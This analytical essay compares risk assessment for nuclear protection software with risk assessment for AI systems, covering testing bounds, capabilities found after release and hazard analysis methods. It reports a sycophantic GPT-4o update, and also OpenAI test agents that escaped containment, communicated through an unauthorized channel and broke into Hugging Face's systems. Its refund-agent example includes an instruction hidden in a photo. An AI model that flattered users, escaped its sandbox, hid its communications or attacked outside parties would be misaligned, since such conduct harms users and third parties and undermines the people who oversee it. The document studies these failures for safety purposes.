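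The committee pointed out that an analyst can't stay neutral in this dispute, because leaving software out of a fault tree amounts to assuming that it never fails. General Electric had left software out of the PRA for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, reasoning that quality assurance had dealt with software failure. For its AP600 reactor, Westinghouse put the probability of failures common to all types of software module in the protection system at 1.2×10⁻⁶ per demand.

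The committee agreed that including a software failure probability was better than ignoring software, at least for judging how much digital failures affect the whole plant. It also concluded that assigning this probability was not substantially different from assigning one to many other rare events. Nancy Leveson, a committee member and software safety researcher, did not agree with the second conclusion.

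Her doubt is reasonable, because an analyst can estimate the chance of a rare pipe break from the record of many similar pipes, but finding a fault in one program does little to help predict where another has faults. PRAs already contain probabilities based mainly on expert judgment, as the committee could argue, but that better justifies using a rough number to compare designs than adding Westinghouse's 1.2×10⁻⁶ to a total and comparing the total with a safety limit. At the time, NRC staff did not consider the available methods developed enough for standard practice. The Federal Aviation Administration did not use software failure probabilities and relied instead on a standard for how developers write and check their programs.

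### Three thousand tests

The most direct evidence about a program comes from running it. In statistical testing, the tester draws demands at random from the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in real use. For a protection system, one test might simulate a pipe break, with pressure and water level changing as they would in the plant. The tester records whether the system responds correctly, and the results give an upper bound on its failure probability.

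If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p.

For *p* = 0.001, this requires passing 2,995 tests without a failure. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests, and Westinghouse's figure would require 2.5 million, which would take 48 years on one test machine at ten minutes a test. If the program fails a test, its developers correct the fault and the count restarts from zero, because the corrected program is a different program.

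Littlewood and Strigini, two software reliability researchers, argued in the 1990s that testing can't demonstrate the ultra-high reliability that some systems need. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours with 95 percent confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. A shorter run without failures doesn't justify much optimism by itself. If someone starts with no idea of the failure rate (a flat distribution over all rates) and the program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will survive the next 1,000 is only one half. They accepted that other evidence, such as a careful development process, could strengthen the case, but not enough to close so large a gap.

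A protection system doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and an upper bound of 1 failure per 1,000 demands is achievable. Britain's Nuclear Electric tested large parts of the protection software for its Sizewell B reactor and kept testing to estimate its reliability more accurately, although the license reportedly didn't require a numerical estimate.

But the bound holds only if the test demands represent the real ones. Canadian specialists quoted by the National Research Council objected that it is difficult to produce a statistically valid set of the accidents that a protection system must guard against. Most of those accidents have never happened, so the profile has to come from a list of scenarios that may be incomplete. If 2 percent of real demands are of a kind missing from the profile, and the program fails on half of them, its failure probability is at least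 1 percent, ten times the bound from 3,000 clean tests. More tests drawn from the same profile wouldn't reveal these failures.

### Evidence from development and operation

A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, uses evidence about how developers wrote the program. Analysts grade the quality of each development stage, such as requirements, design, coding and checking, and enter the grades along with facts such as the program's size. The network uses these to calculate a probability distribution for the number of faults left in the program, and then a distribution for the program's failure probability. Analysts can update that distribution with test results.

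For example, suppose the network gives a program a 50 percent chance of having a dangerous fault, and a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 if it has one. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance of a fault falls to about 5 percent and the average failure probability to about 1 in 21,000. Testing alone could have supported only 1 in 1,000. But if the network had started with a 90 percent chance of a fault, the same tests would give only about 1 in 3,200. The improvement over testing alone depends on the table that converts "good design" into a number of faults, and protection programs fail too rarely to check that table well.

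Liu and colleagues, in an Idaho National Laboratory study for the NRC, searched 1,580 event reports from American plants for 2016 to 2023 and found 43 digital failures, 20 of them related to software. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about 5.6 percent of all such shutdowns in the period. A broader industry database for 1997 to 2023 had 636 digital failures, and software played a part in 178 of them. The records list no known cause for 109 of those 178.

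These counts lack denominators because the records don't consistently show how many digital devices the plants had, how long they ran or how often they were called on to operate. The digital share of event reports rose from 1.4 percent in 2016 to 5.6 percent in 2023, but this doesn't show whether digital equipment became less reliable or just more common. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data are good enough to identify failure modes but not yet to estimate failure rates routinely.

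Liu and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of common-cause failure that analysts have often treated as one. In an internal common-cause failure, redundant digital channels fail together, like the four channels running one program. In an external one, a single digital failure disrupts several plant systems or misleads the operators. They recommend modeling external failures as explicit connections in the fault tree, like the water tank shared by two safety systems, because a general factor for redundant hardware doesn't describe them.

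### Six teams and one imaginary reactor

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency tested how far analysts agree by giving six organizations the same fictional reactor, and reported the results in *Digital I&C PSA* (2024). ("PSA," probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) In the accident scenario, the reactor lost its normal feedwater supply, and a digital protection system had to shut it down and start the emergency systems. Each team built its own model from the same description and input data.

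| Team | Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Chance that the shutdown signal fails | Software's share of the risk of losing the whole protection system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 6.3×10⁻⁵ | 2.5×10⁻⁴ | 66–70% |
| VTT (Finland) | 6.3×10⁻⁵ | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | 66–70% |
| KAERI (South Korea) | 6.3×10⁻⁵ | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | 66–70% |
| GRS (Germany) | 6.7×10⁻⁵ | 3.2×10⁻⁴ | Under 4% |
| ÚJV (Czechia) | 7.3×10⁻⁵ | 4.5×10⁻⁴ | 15% |
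| NRG (Netherlands) | 7.8×10⁻⁵ | 5.4×10⁻⁴ | 29% |

The highest core damage frequency is 1.24 times the lowest. This ratio overstates how closely the models agreed, because every model included the same 5.1×10⁻⁵ from mechanical failures. The digital part alone ranges from 1.2×10⁻⁵ to 2.7×10⁻⁵, a factor of about 2.3.

The last column matters more to an engineer deciding what to improve. Three teams' results would have told her that software was the main problem, while GRS's would have told her that it hardly mattered. GRS assumed that a software fault in one copy would disable the others only about 4 percent of the time, while most teams assumed that it always would. ÚJV divided the given software failure probability of 1 in 10,000 among the programs in a subsystem, while the others applied it to each program. NRG and ÚJV also had trouble modeling hardware, because 16 identical input modules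 can fail in 65,535 combinations, too many for their PRA tool. They counted any failure of four or more modules as a failure of all 16, which made the modules' contribution to risk about ten times larger than in the other models.

Once the agency's analysts adjusted for these choices, the six core damage frequencies agreed to within 1 percent. The differences had therefore come from the teams' judgments about what fails together rather than from how they did the calculation.

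The real disagreement is probably larger than the table shows, because the teams had already settled the most divisive questions. Porthin, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C*, report "extreme variability" in the early results, caused by different choices about which components could share a failure. The teams then adopted a common, conservative definition. They had also agreed on illustrative software failure probabilities, so the spread doesn't include disagreement about those values, which are the hardest to know. In most of the models, software dominated the results once its failure probability reached 1 in 1,000, which is the bound that 3,000 tests without a failure support.

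More detailed models might not help. Fault trees represent timing and the order of events poorly, so some researchers have proposed dynamic models that follow a digital system from moment to moment. Porthin and colleagues object that such models need even more inputs that nobody can estimate well.

The agency's follow-up exercise uses a more realistic plant with a second, different protection system and a hard-wired backup. Five organizations took part. In *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026) expect the agency's safety committee to endorse the final report by the end of 2026. VTT has already published its results in *Probabilistic risk assessment of a digital I&C architecture* (2025). Digital systems contributed little to the total risk in VTT's model, partly because of simplifications in the imaginary plant. The most important digital failures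 were false signals that stopped the normal feedwater and so started the accident. The first exercise had left out false signals.

VTT also found that the beta-factor model, a common shortcut, can underestimate risk even though it assumes that a shared cause disables every copy of a component at once. If eight modules each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and 4 percent of each module's failures have a shared cause, the model gives a probability of 0.00004 that a shared cause disables all eight. If shared causes instead disable two modules at a time, there must be four times as many of these events to produce the same failure rate per module, because each event accounts for two failures instead of eight. A system that fails when any two modules fail is then four times as likely to fail from a shared cause as the model predicts.

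### What the NRC asks for

Since 1993, the NRC's policy has avoided relying on a software failure probability. An applicant has to assess the defense in depth and diversity of a proposed digital system and analyze each postulated common-cause failure for each event in the plant's accident analysis. In effect, engineers assume that the protection software fails just when a pipe breaks, and work out whether the rest of the plant and its operators can cope. If they can't, the traditional remedy is a backup that the same fault is unlikely to disable.

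The imaginary reactor shows why this makes sense. The teams' figures imply that it loses feedwater about 0.05 times a year. If 3,000 tests support only a 1 in 1,000 bound for the protection software, software failures could contribute up to

0.05 × 0.001 = 5×10⁻⁵ per year,

about as much as all the mechanical failures together. A backup that fails one time in 100 would reduce this to 5×10⁻⁷. Demonstrating 1 in 100 for the backup takes about 300 tests, while demonstrating 1 in 100,000 for the main system alone would take 300,000. The calculation is valid only if the two systems fail independently.

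The National Research Council's committee warned that independence between systems is easier to claim than to achieve. It advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to rely on different programming languages, design teams or suppliers, which it called "nameplate" diversity. Two teams given the same mistaken specification can write the same error into both programs. The committee preferred differences in hardware, operating systems and especially function, such as having one system shut the reactor down on high pressure and another on low water level.

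Backups cost money and add equipment that can itself fail. In August 2022, the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to justify their level of protection, which could include having no diverse automatic backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The proposal kept the existing route and added a risk-informed one. The commissioners issued their decision in May 2023, and the NRC revised its review guidance to match in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024).

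The newer route makes the missing failure probability more important, but operating data can't yet supply it, according to the 2026 study sponsored by the NRC. An applicant can partly get around this by setting the software's failure probability to 1 and calculating the plant's risk. If the risk stays acceptably low, the true probability isn't needed. Otherwise, the case for omitting a backup depends on the kind of estimate that the regulator avoided using for thirty years.

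### Learned systems

A learned system, such as a language model, gets its behavior from training on data instead of from instructions a programmer wrote to a specification. Much of the nuclear experience with software still applies. A learned system doesn't wear out, and its faults can stay hidden until an input triggers them. Every copy of one version has the same faults, so having two copies check each other's work is a weak safeguard. If developers retrain the system, the earlier tests no longer establish a bound for the new version.

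The testing bound is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI system than to a protection program. A protection program reads a limited set of measurements, such as pressure, temperature and water level, and either sends a signal or does not. Its specification is fixed, so a tester knows the right response to each demand. A general-purpose AI system accepts almost any text, and people can disagree about whether its answer to a request for legal advice was a failure. Its users can change what they ask for from month to month, which makes past operational profiles a poor guide to future use. Some users also search deliberately for inputs that make it misbehave. They may find in an afternoon a cluster of failure-causing inputs that random use would reach once in a billion requests, and they can publish it.

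AI developers have far more data. A system that handles a million requests a day receives 3,000 demands in under five minutes, though this helps only if somebody notices the failures. The same volume makes a bound of 1 in 1,000 much less reassuring. At that failure probability, the imaginary reactor's protection system, which is needed about once in 20 years, would fail on a real demand once in 20,000 years, while the AI system would fail a thousand times a day.

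For AI too, engineers can assume the system fails and check whether everything else can cope, without needing a failure probability. This works best when the system can act in only a few ways, such as opening or closing a valve. For a system that can write programs, send messages and spend money, the engineers would first have to list what a failure could cause.

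## AI capabilities and uses found only after release

Developers would have to write such a list before release, from what they know about the system at that point. With language models, they and everyone else have often learned important things later. A late discovery can be any of these:

- a latent ability, which the model already had and a new prompt (the text someone gives it) brings out
- an added ability, which comes from new tools, surrounding software or further training
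- an unplanned use, for which people adopt the model although its developer hadn't prepared for it
- a missed behavior, which the model already had at release but the developer's tests failed to reveal

More thorough testing before release might have found a latent ability or a missed behavior, but not an ability that depends on a tool nobody had built yet. Testing a model also doesn't show what people will use it for.

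### Five words that quadrupled a score

In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the question. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 as a model that could learn from such examples, so this ability was known from the start. In early 2022, Google researchers wrote out the intermediate steps in each example. The model then wrote out steps for the new question too, and answered more questions correctly.

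In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left the examples out of the prompt. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then gave that reasoning back to it with a request for the final answer. They ran these tests in April and May 2022 on text-davinci-002, which OpenAI already offered to customers. The table shows how often the model solved the math word problems in two standard collections.

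| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with the steps written out | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The model was the same in every row. A careful tester who used eight ordinary examples would have reported 15.6 percent on GSM8K, although five extra words in the prompt could get 40.7 percent. Google's PaLM model improved about as much, from 12.5 to 43.0 percent, so the effect wasn't limited to one model.

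The phrase didn't help with common-sense questions. The score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 12.7 to 54.8 percent, but guessing gets about half of such questions right. The 12.7 percent therefore suggests that the model wasn't giving its answers in a form the scoring could read. When Kojima and colleagues changed only the words that asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3 percent without any step-by-step reasoning. The same change raised the MultiArith score only to 22.7 percent, so the gain in arithmetic was real.

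A reasonable test understated an AI model's ability to solve school math problems by a large factor. That ability isn't dangerous in itself, but the same error could happen with an ability that a risk estimate depends on.

Developers have since built this discovery into their models. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they reply, so a tester no longer has to know the phrase.

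### Gains without retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared prompting with other ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it a web browser or having it choose among many attempted answers. They needed a common unit because different techniques help with different tasks. Suppose developers trained a model with an amount of computation C, and an enhancement raises its score. If a model without the enhancement would need training computation C′ to reach the same score, then

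compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

For example, researchers made Toolformer by further training a small language model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation. On those tests, the extra training therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. It took about 0.1 percent as much computation as the original training.

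Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues examined had gains above 5, and the extra training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. But some were expensive to run. One agent, a program that has a model plan, act and learn from its mistakes, had a gain above 10 on a programming test but cost about 80 times as much per use.

An addition that takes little computation can match five or twenty times the training computation on some tasks without making the model as good overall. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and little else. One method of training models to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves and took most results from the papers that introduced each technique, whose authors had reason to choose tests on which it did well.

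They conclude that a developer judging whether a model is safe to release may have to consider what later enhancements could add to it. Many people can make these enhancements because they cost far less than training a new model, and people have continued to make them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition in abstract reasoning, identifies "refinement loops" as the year's main theme. In these loops, software repeatedly uses feedback to improve a solution, and some people built them around commercial models.

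### One model, two scores

The software around a model can also hide an ability the model already has. ARC Prize, the foundation behind that competition, runs a test called ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of small games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and determines what the model can remember.

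In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* explained a surprisingly low result for its GPT-5.6 Sol model. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model scored 13.3 percent on the public games with this harness, and 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them.

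OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so the model's customers had been using the better configuration before people who followed the benchmark learned of the higher score. This was mainly a measurement failure, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing it that way.

ARC Prize's results support OpenAI's explanation. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for OpenAI's next model on the day it launched, one with the Standard harness and one with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and summarizing long records. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons.

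| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies. For a risk estimate, the higher score of 99.9 percent is more relevant because it is closer to what someone trying to get the most out of the model would achieve. That run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7 percent run.

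Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. With that same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still eight times Sol's score.

Before launching the test, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when the systems solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The test's designers knew which ability to watch but underestimated how far it would develop.

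### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI withdrew the update because of widespread reports of this behavior, including support for delusions.

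OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released the update. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off," but OpenAI released it. The company had discussed sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

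OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

In NASA's terms, sycophancy was an underappreciated risk rather than an unknown one, because OpenAI knew it could happen but hadn't checked whether it was happening. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published description of how its models should behave has a section against sycophancy.

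In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to the combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and the new reward weakened an older one that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's trials with users also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so the training and the trials shared a weakness, like two pumps with the same maintenance error. A larger trial using the same ratings would probably have produced favorable results too.

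The episode also drew OpenAI's attention to an unplanned use. When GPT-4o launched in May 2024, personal advice wasn't a main focus of the company's safety work. A year later, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than before. It had foreseen part of this, since it already tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had underestimated how common such conversations would become.

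Growth in one use can raise total harm even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports 500 million weekly users. Suppose one in 1,000 of them asks about a rash personal decision each week, and the model wrongly encourages 1 percent of those who ask. That makes 5,000 bad answers a week. If such questions become ten times as common, there will be 50,000, although a test would still find a 1 percent error rate.

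### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, agents based on the models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An AI system can do harm as soon as someone runs it, so a risk assessment that covers only dangers that appear after release would miss this kind of accident.

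Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for about a week.

It is hard to establish whether OpenAI had analyzed the possibility that agents in a test might harm an outside party. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) lists the risks that its network controls were supposed to address: uncontrolled outgoing traffic, connections to forbidden destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. OpenAI had therefore considered that a model might get out, but the list doesn't include what the model might then do to someone else's computers. In reactor-model terms, OpenAI had identified the initiating event but apparently not the rest of the accident sequence.

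*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) can't settle the question. It focused on how and why the agents acted as they did, and didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation process or planned remedies. The investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI's written policies are also ambiguous. Its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, assesses the likelihood of severe harm "in the context of deployment" and requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its Critical level of capability. But AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 version prominently includes risks from the internal use of misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers didn't intend). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance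 Framework* explicitly covers severe harm from development, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. No reported damage from the Hugging Face incident comes close to that scale, so an analyst following this definition could still have left the scenario out.

OpenAI had most likely considered both escapes and catastrophes, but hadn't worked through a scenario in which a routine test damages another company. It may have analyzed that scenario without publishing the results. According to TNW's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company has since concluded that the Preparedness Framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

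OpenAI also had precursors. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating through an unauthorized channel and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27 and that the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company hadn't yet understood what these events meant for containment. As at Davis-Besse in 1977, people saw part of the accident in advance without recognizing where it could lead.

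The technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Yet OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI had let some agents reason far more than its products allow. So at least two of the three conditions were common in this test. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. These disclosures make the "outlier" description harder to accept, though they don't show that such events became more frequent, because both companies had a new reason to check their records.

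In later experiments, OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about the product, but it also means that a safety test of the product provides little evidence about the risk from the same model in a laboratory test.

### How often does this happen?

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often a release leads to surprises, because people remember the surprising releases and don't write up the others.

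People had also predicted some of the surprises in general terms. A decade before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's researchers had described models that cheat to get a higher score. But one of the three investigators was still surprised, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* indicates. The prediction that models would cheat on tests was correct, but it was too vague for anyone at OpenAI to know from it that Hugging Face needed protection.

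Calculating a rate of late discoveries requires counting the occasions on which one could have happened. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. If the withdrawn update was one of them, the rate of serious failures was one in five. With so few updates, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 72 percent.

The participation rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests and that about 700 joined the attack. If there were at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5 percent took part. But of the 533 agents using the unauthorized channel during the attack, more than 90 percent joined. Neither percentage gives the chance that the next round of tests will harm an outsider. The denominator for that estimate is the number of comparable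 rounds of tests, because the agents influenced one another and the 700 are therefore closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

A better study would choose the models before anyone knew how they would turn out. Suppose researchers follow 40 new models for a year each, and every developer files a dated list of the dangerous abilities, uses and behaviors it has considered. Six models have a serious late discovery, but in four of those cases the danger was already on the developer's list. The rate of late discovery is then 6 in 40, or 15 percent, but the developer's list missed the danger in only 2 of 40 cases, or 5 percent. Someone working from news reports would see the six cases but would not know that they came from a group of 40 models.

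The researchers would also have to repeat the original tests on the same model at the end of the year, first with the best new prompts and then with new tools, to separate abilities the model already had from those the tools added. For unplanned uses, they would need to know how many conversations served each purpose. They would also have to record how hard anyone had looked for each of the four kinds of discovery. Developers hold most of this information. If outsiders count only published incidents, a company that investigates its own systems thoroughly will look more dangerous than one that never checks.

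## Searching systematically for AI harm scenarios

A developer's list of dangers is limited by the search that produced it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that some AI companies' safety policies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Older industries have several systematic methods, and analysts have begun to try them on AI.

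An invented example shows what each method adds. An online shop uses a language model as its refund agent. The agent reads a customer's message and any attached photos, looks up the order and applies the shop's refund policy. It can pay refunds of up to $200 through the shop's payment system and passes larger claims to a supervisor, who can also suspend the agent.

### Categories and guide words

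The simplest way to start is with a taxonomy, a sorted list of kinds of harm. The AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues at MIT first published in 2024, gathers risks from many earlier lists and sorts them by subject, such as privacy or discrimination, and by cause. The causal categories are based on whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment.

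For each category of harm, an analyst looks for a way the refund agent could cause it. Under privacy, the agent might reveal a customer's address to anyone who knows the order number. Under discrimination, it might accept complaints in fluent English more readily than other complaints. A manager worried mainly about fraud could easily have missed both.

Chemical companies have used a more mechanical method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), since the 1970s. A team divides a plant into sections, states what each section should do, and applies a fixed set of guide words to find ways it could deviate from that. A team studying the refund agent would state that it should pay the right customer the amount owed once the shop has the returned goods.

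| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The customer gets nothing | A typing error in the order number |
| More | The customer gets too much | The agent reads a price in yen as dollars |
| Part of | The refund covers one item of three | The agent reads only the first page of the order |
| As well as | The customer also gets someone else's details | Two orders have similar numbers |
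| Other than | A different customer gets the money | Two customers share a name |
| Early | The agent pays before the goods come back | It accepts a photo of a postal receipt |

The guide words supply the middle column almost automatically, but people have to think of the causes. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, concedes that HAZOP and similar methods depend on brainstorming and subjective judgment. Primatech also warns that dividing the system into large sections saves time but may hide scenarios. For example, a team that treats "check the order and pay" as one step may not ask what happens between checking the order and paying.

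### Accidents in which nothing fails

Some accidents happen even when every part works as designed. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor and warmed it with a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside, but it did, and gas built up. The automatic safety equipment then closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, and the reactor burst.

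Nancy Leveson, who had doubted the National Research Council's view of software failure probabilities, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, work out when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
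4. Find out how each of these could come about.

One of the refund agent's commands is "pay." Paying twice would be dangerous, so the analyst looks for a way it could happen. Suppose the payment system takes up to 60 seconds to confirm a payment, but the agent wrongly treats the payment as failed and sends a second if it has received no confirmation after 30. Both programs did what their designers intended, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts would probably miss the problem. The supervisor's command to suspend the agent can also go wrong. A late suspension lets a fraud continue, and one that lasts too long keeps honest customers waiting for their money.

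Mylius applied STPA to a proposed arrangement for stopping an untrusted AI agent from leaking its developer's code. He found, among other dangers, that the responsible team might be slow to shut the agent down after an attempted leak. He presents the work as a demonstration, in which he took a list of 18 hazards as given and analyzed one of them. His analysis therefore broadened the search for causes but didn't test whether the list contained the right hazards.

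Leveson claims in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA can identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that people used to find only in operation. Aven's term "unknown knowns" fits better, at least for Moerdijk. The catalyst had changed since the tests that showed it was safe, and the new version had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites. An STPA team that believed, as the plant's staff did, that the catalyst was safe could have listed "warm the reactor" as a command and still seen nothing wrong with it. STPA would have helped if it had prompted someone to check that belief.

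### Incident records, workshops and language models

Analysts can also start from what has gone wrong elsewhere. They might read in an incident database about a chatbot that promised a refund its company's rules didn't allow, and then check whether the refund agent could do the same. A real case is hard to dismiss as far-fetched. But it happened to a different system with different safeguards, so the analyst still has to work out how it would unfold at this shop.

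Workshops draw on knowledge that nobody has written down. A fraud investigator knows how people fake photos of broken goods. A warehouse worker knows that returned parcels can sit for days before anyone scans them. Customers can describe harms that staff never see, such as missing a rent payment while a refund is pending. Participants in the car experiment neglected causes that their diagram left out, so it makes sense to collect everyone's ideas before showing anyone a list.

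A language model can fill every cell of the HAZOP table in minutes. Mylius expects that a systematic method would let language models take over more of the analysis from human experts. But someone still has to check the results. If the model writes 1,000 scenarios and each takes two minutes to check, the review takes about 33 hours, much of it spent on duplicates.

Ten runs of the same model aren't ten independent analysts either, and the problem is worse if the refund agent also runs on that model. If the model doesn't recognize a trick as dangerous, it may leave the trick off its list of scenarios and also fall for it when acting as the refund agent.

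### A search built on aspects

The most ambitious attempt to combine these methods comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They would rather sample the whole range roughly than study a few familiar dangers closely. Their assessors work through "aspects" of a system in four categories:

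- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as how payment fraud works
- affordances, meaning what the system's surroundings let it do, such as move money
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and natural systems it could harm

Each category branches into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally single hazards. The upper levels are meant to provide broad coverage. The lowest level contains only examples, so assessors have to add their own hazards from incident records, specialist catalogues, experts and language models.

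Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. Even at $200 a payment, the refund agent could pay out $144,000 an hour if it made one payment every five seconds and nothing limited the number of payments.

Assessors also look separately for harm from incompetence, such as an agent misreading an order, and harm from competence. For example, an agent might become very good at talking customers out of refunds they are owed, and a test that counts errors might never detect this.

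They then trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm. One for the refund agent might run as follows:

1. The source is the agent's ability to read photos.
2. The first hazard is a customer who hides an instruction to approve the claim in a photo.
3. In the intermediate step, the agent mistakes the instruction for shop policy and pays.
4. The danger then spreads, because the customer posts the photo online and thousands of people copy it.
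5. The final hazard is that refunds empty the shop's account over a weekend.
6. The harm falls on the staff, whom the shop can't pay.

Wisakanto and colleagues provide a catalogue of mechanisms, which they call propagation operators, for step 4. Assessors can also work backward from the unpaid staff to look for other ways the account could run out of money. They might find the double payments, which have nothing to do with photos.

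They estimate a scenario's probability by splitting it into conditional steps. If there is a 50 percent chance that the photo trick works, a 20 percent chance that someone uses it this year if it does, and a 10 percent chance that it then empties the account, the scenario's probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 percent. They place the result in a broad band instead of claiming precision, and give the harm one of six severity levels.

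In one important respect the method differs from a reactor PRA. Its headline figure is the highest risk level of any scenario, not a sum. Suppose the refund agent has 20 independent scenarios of equal severity, each with a 1 percent chance of happening this year. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

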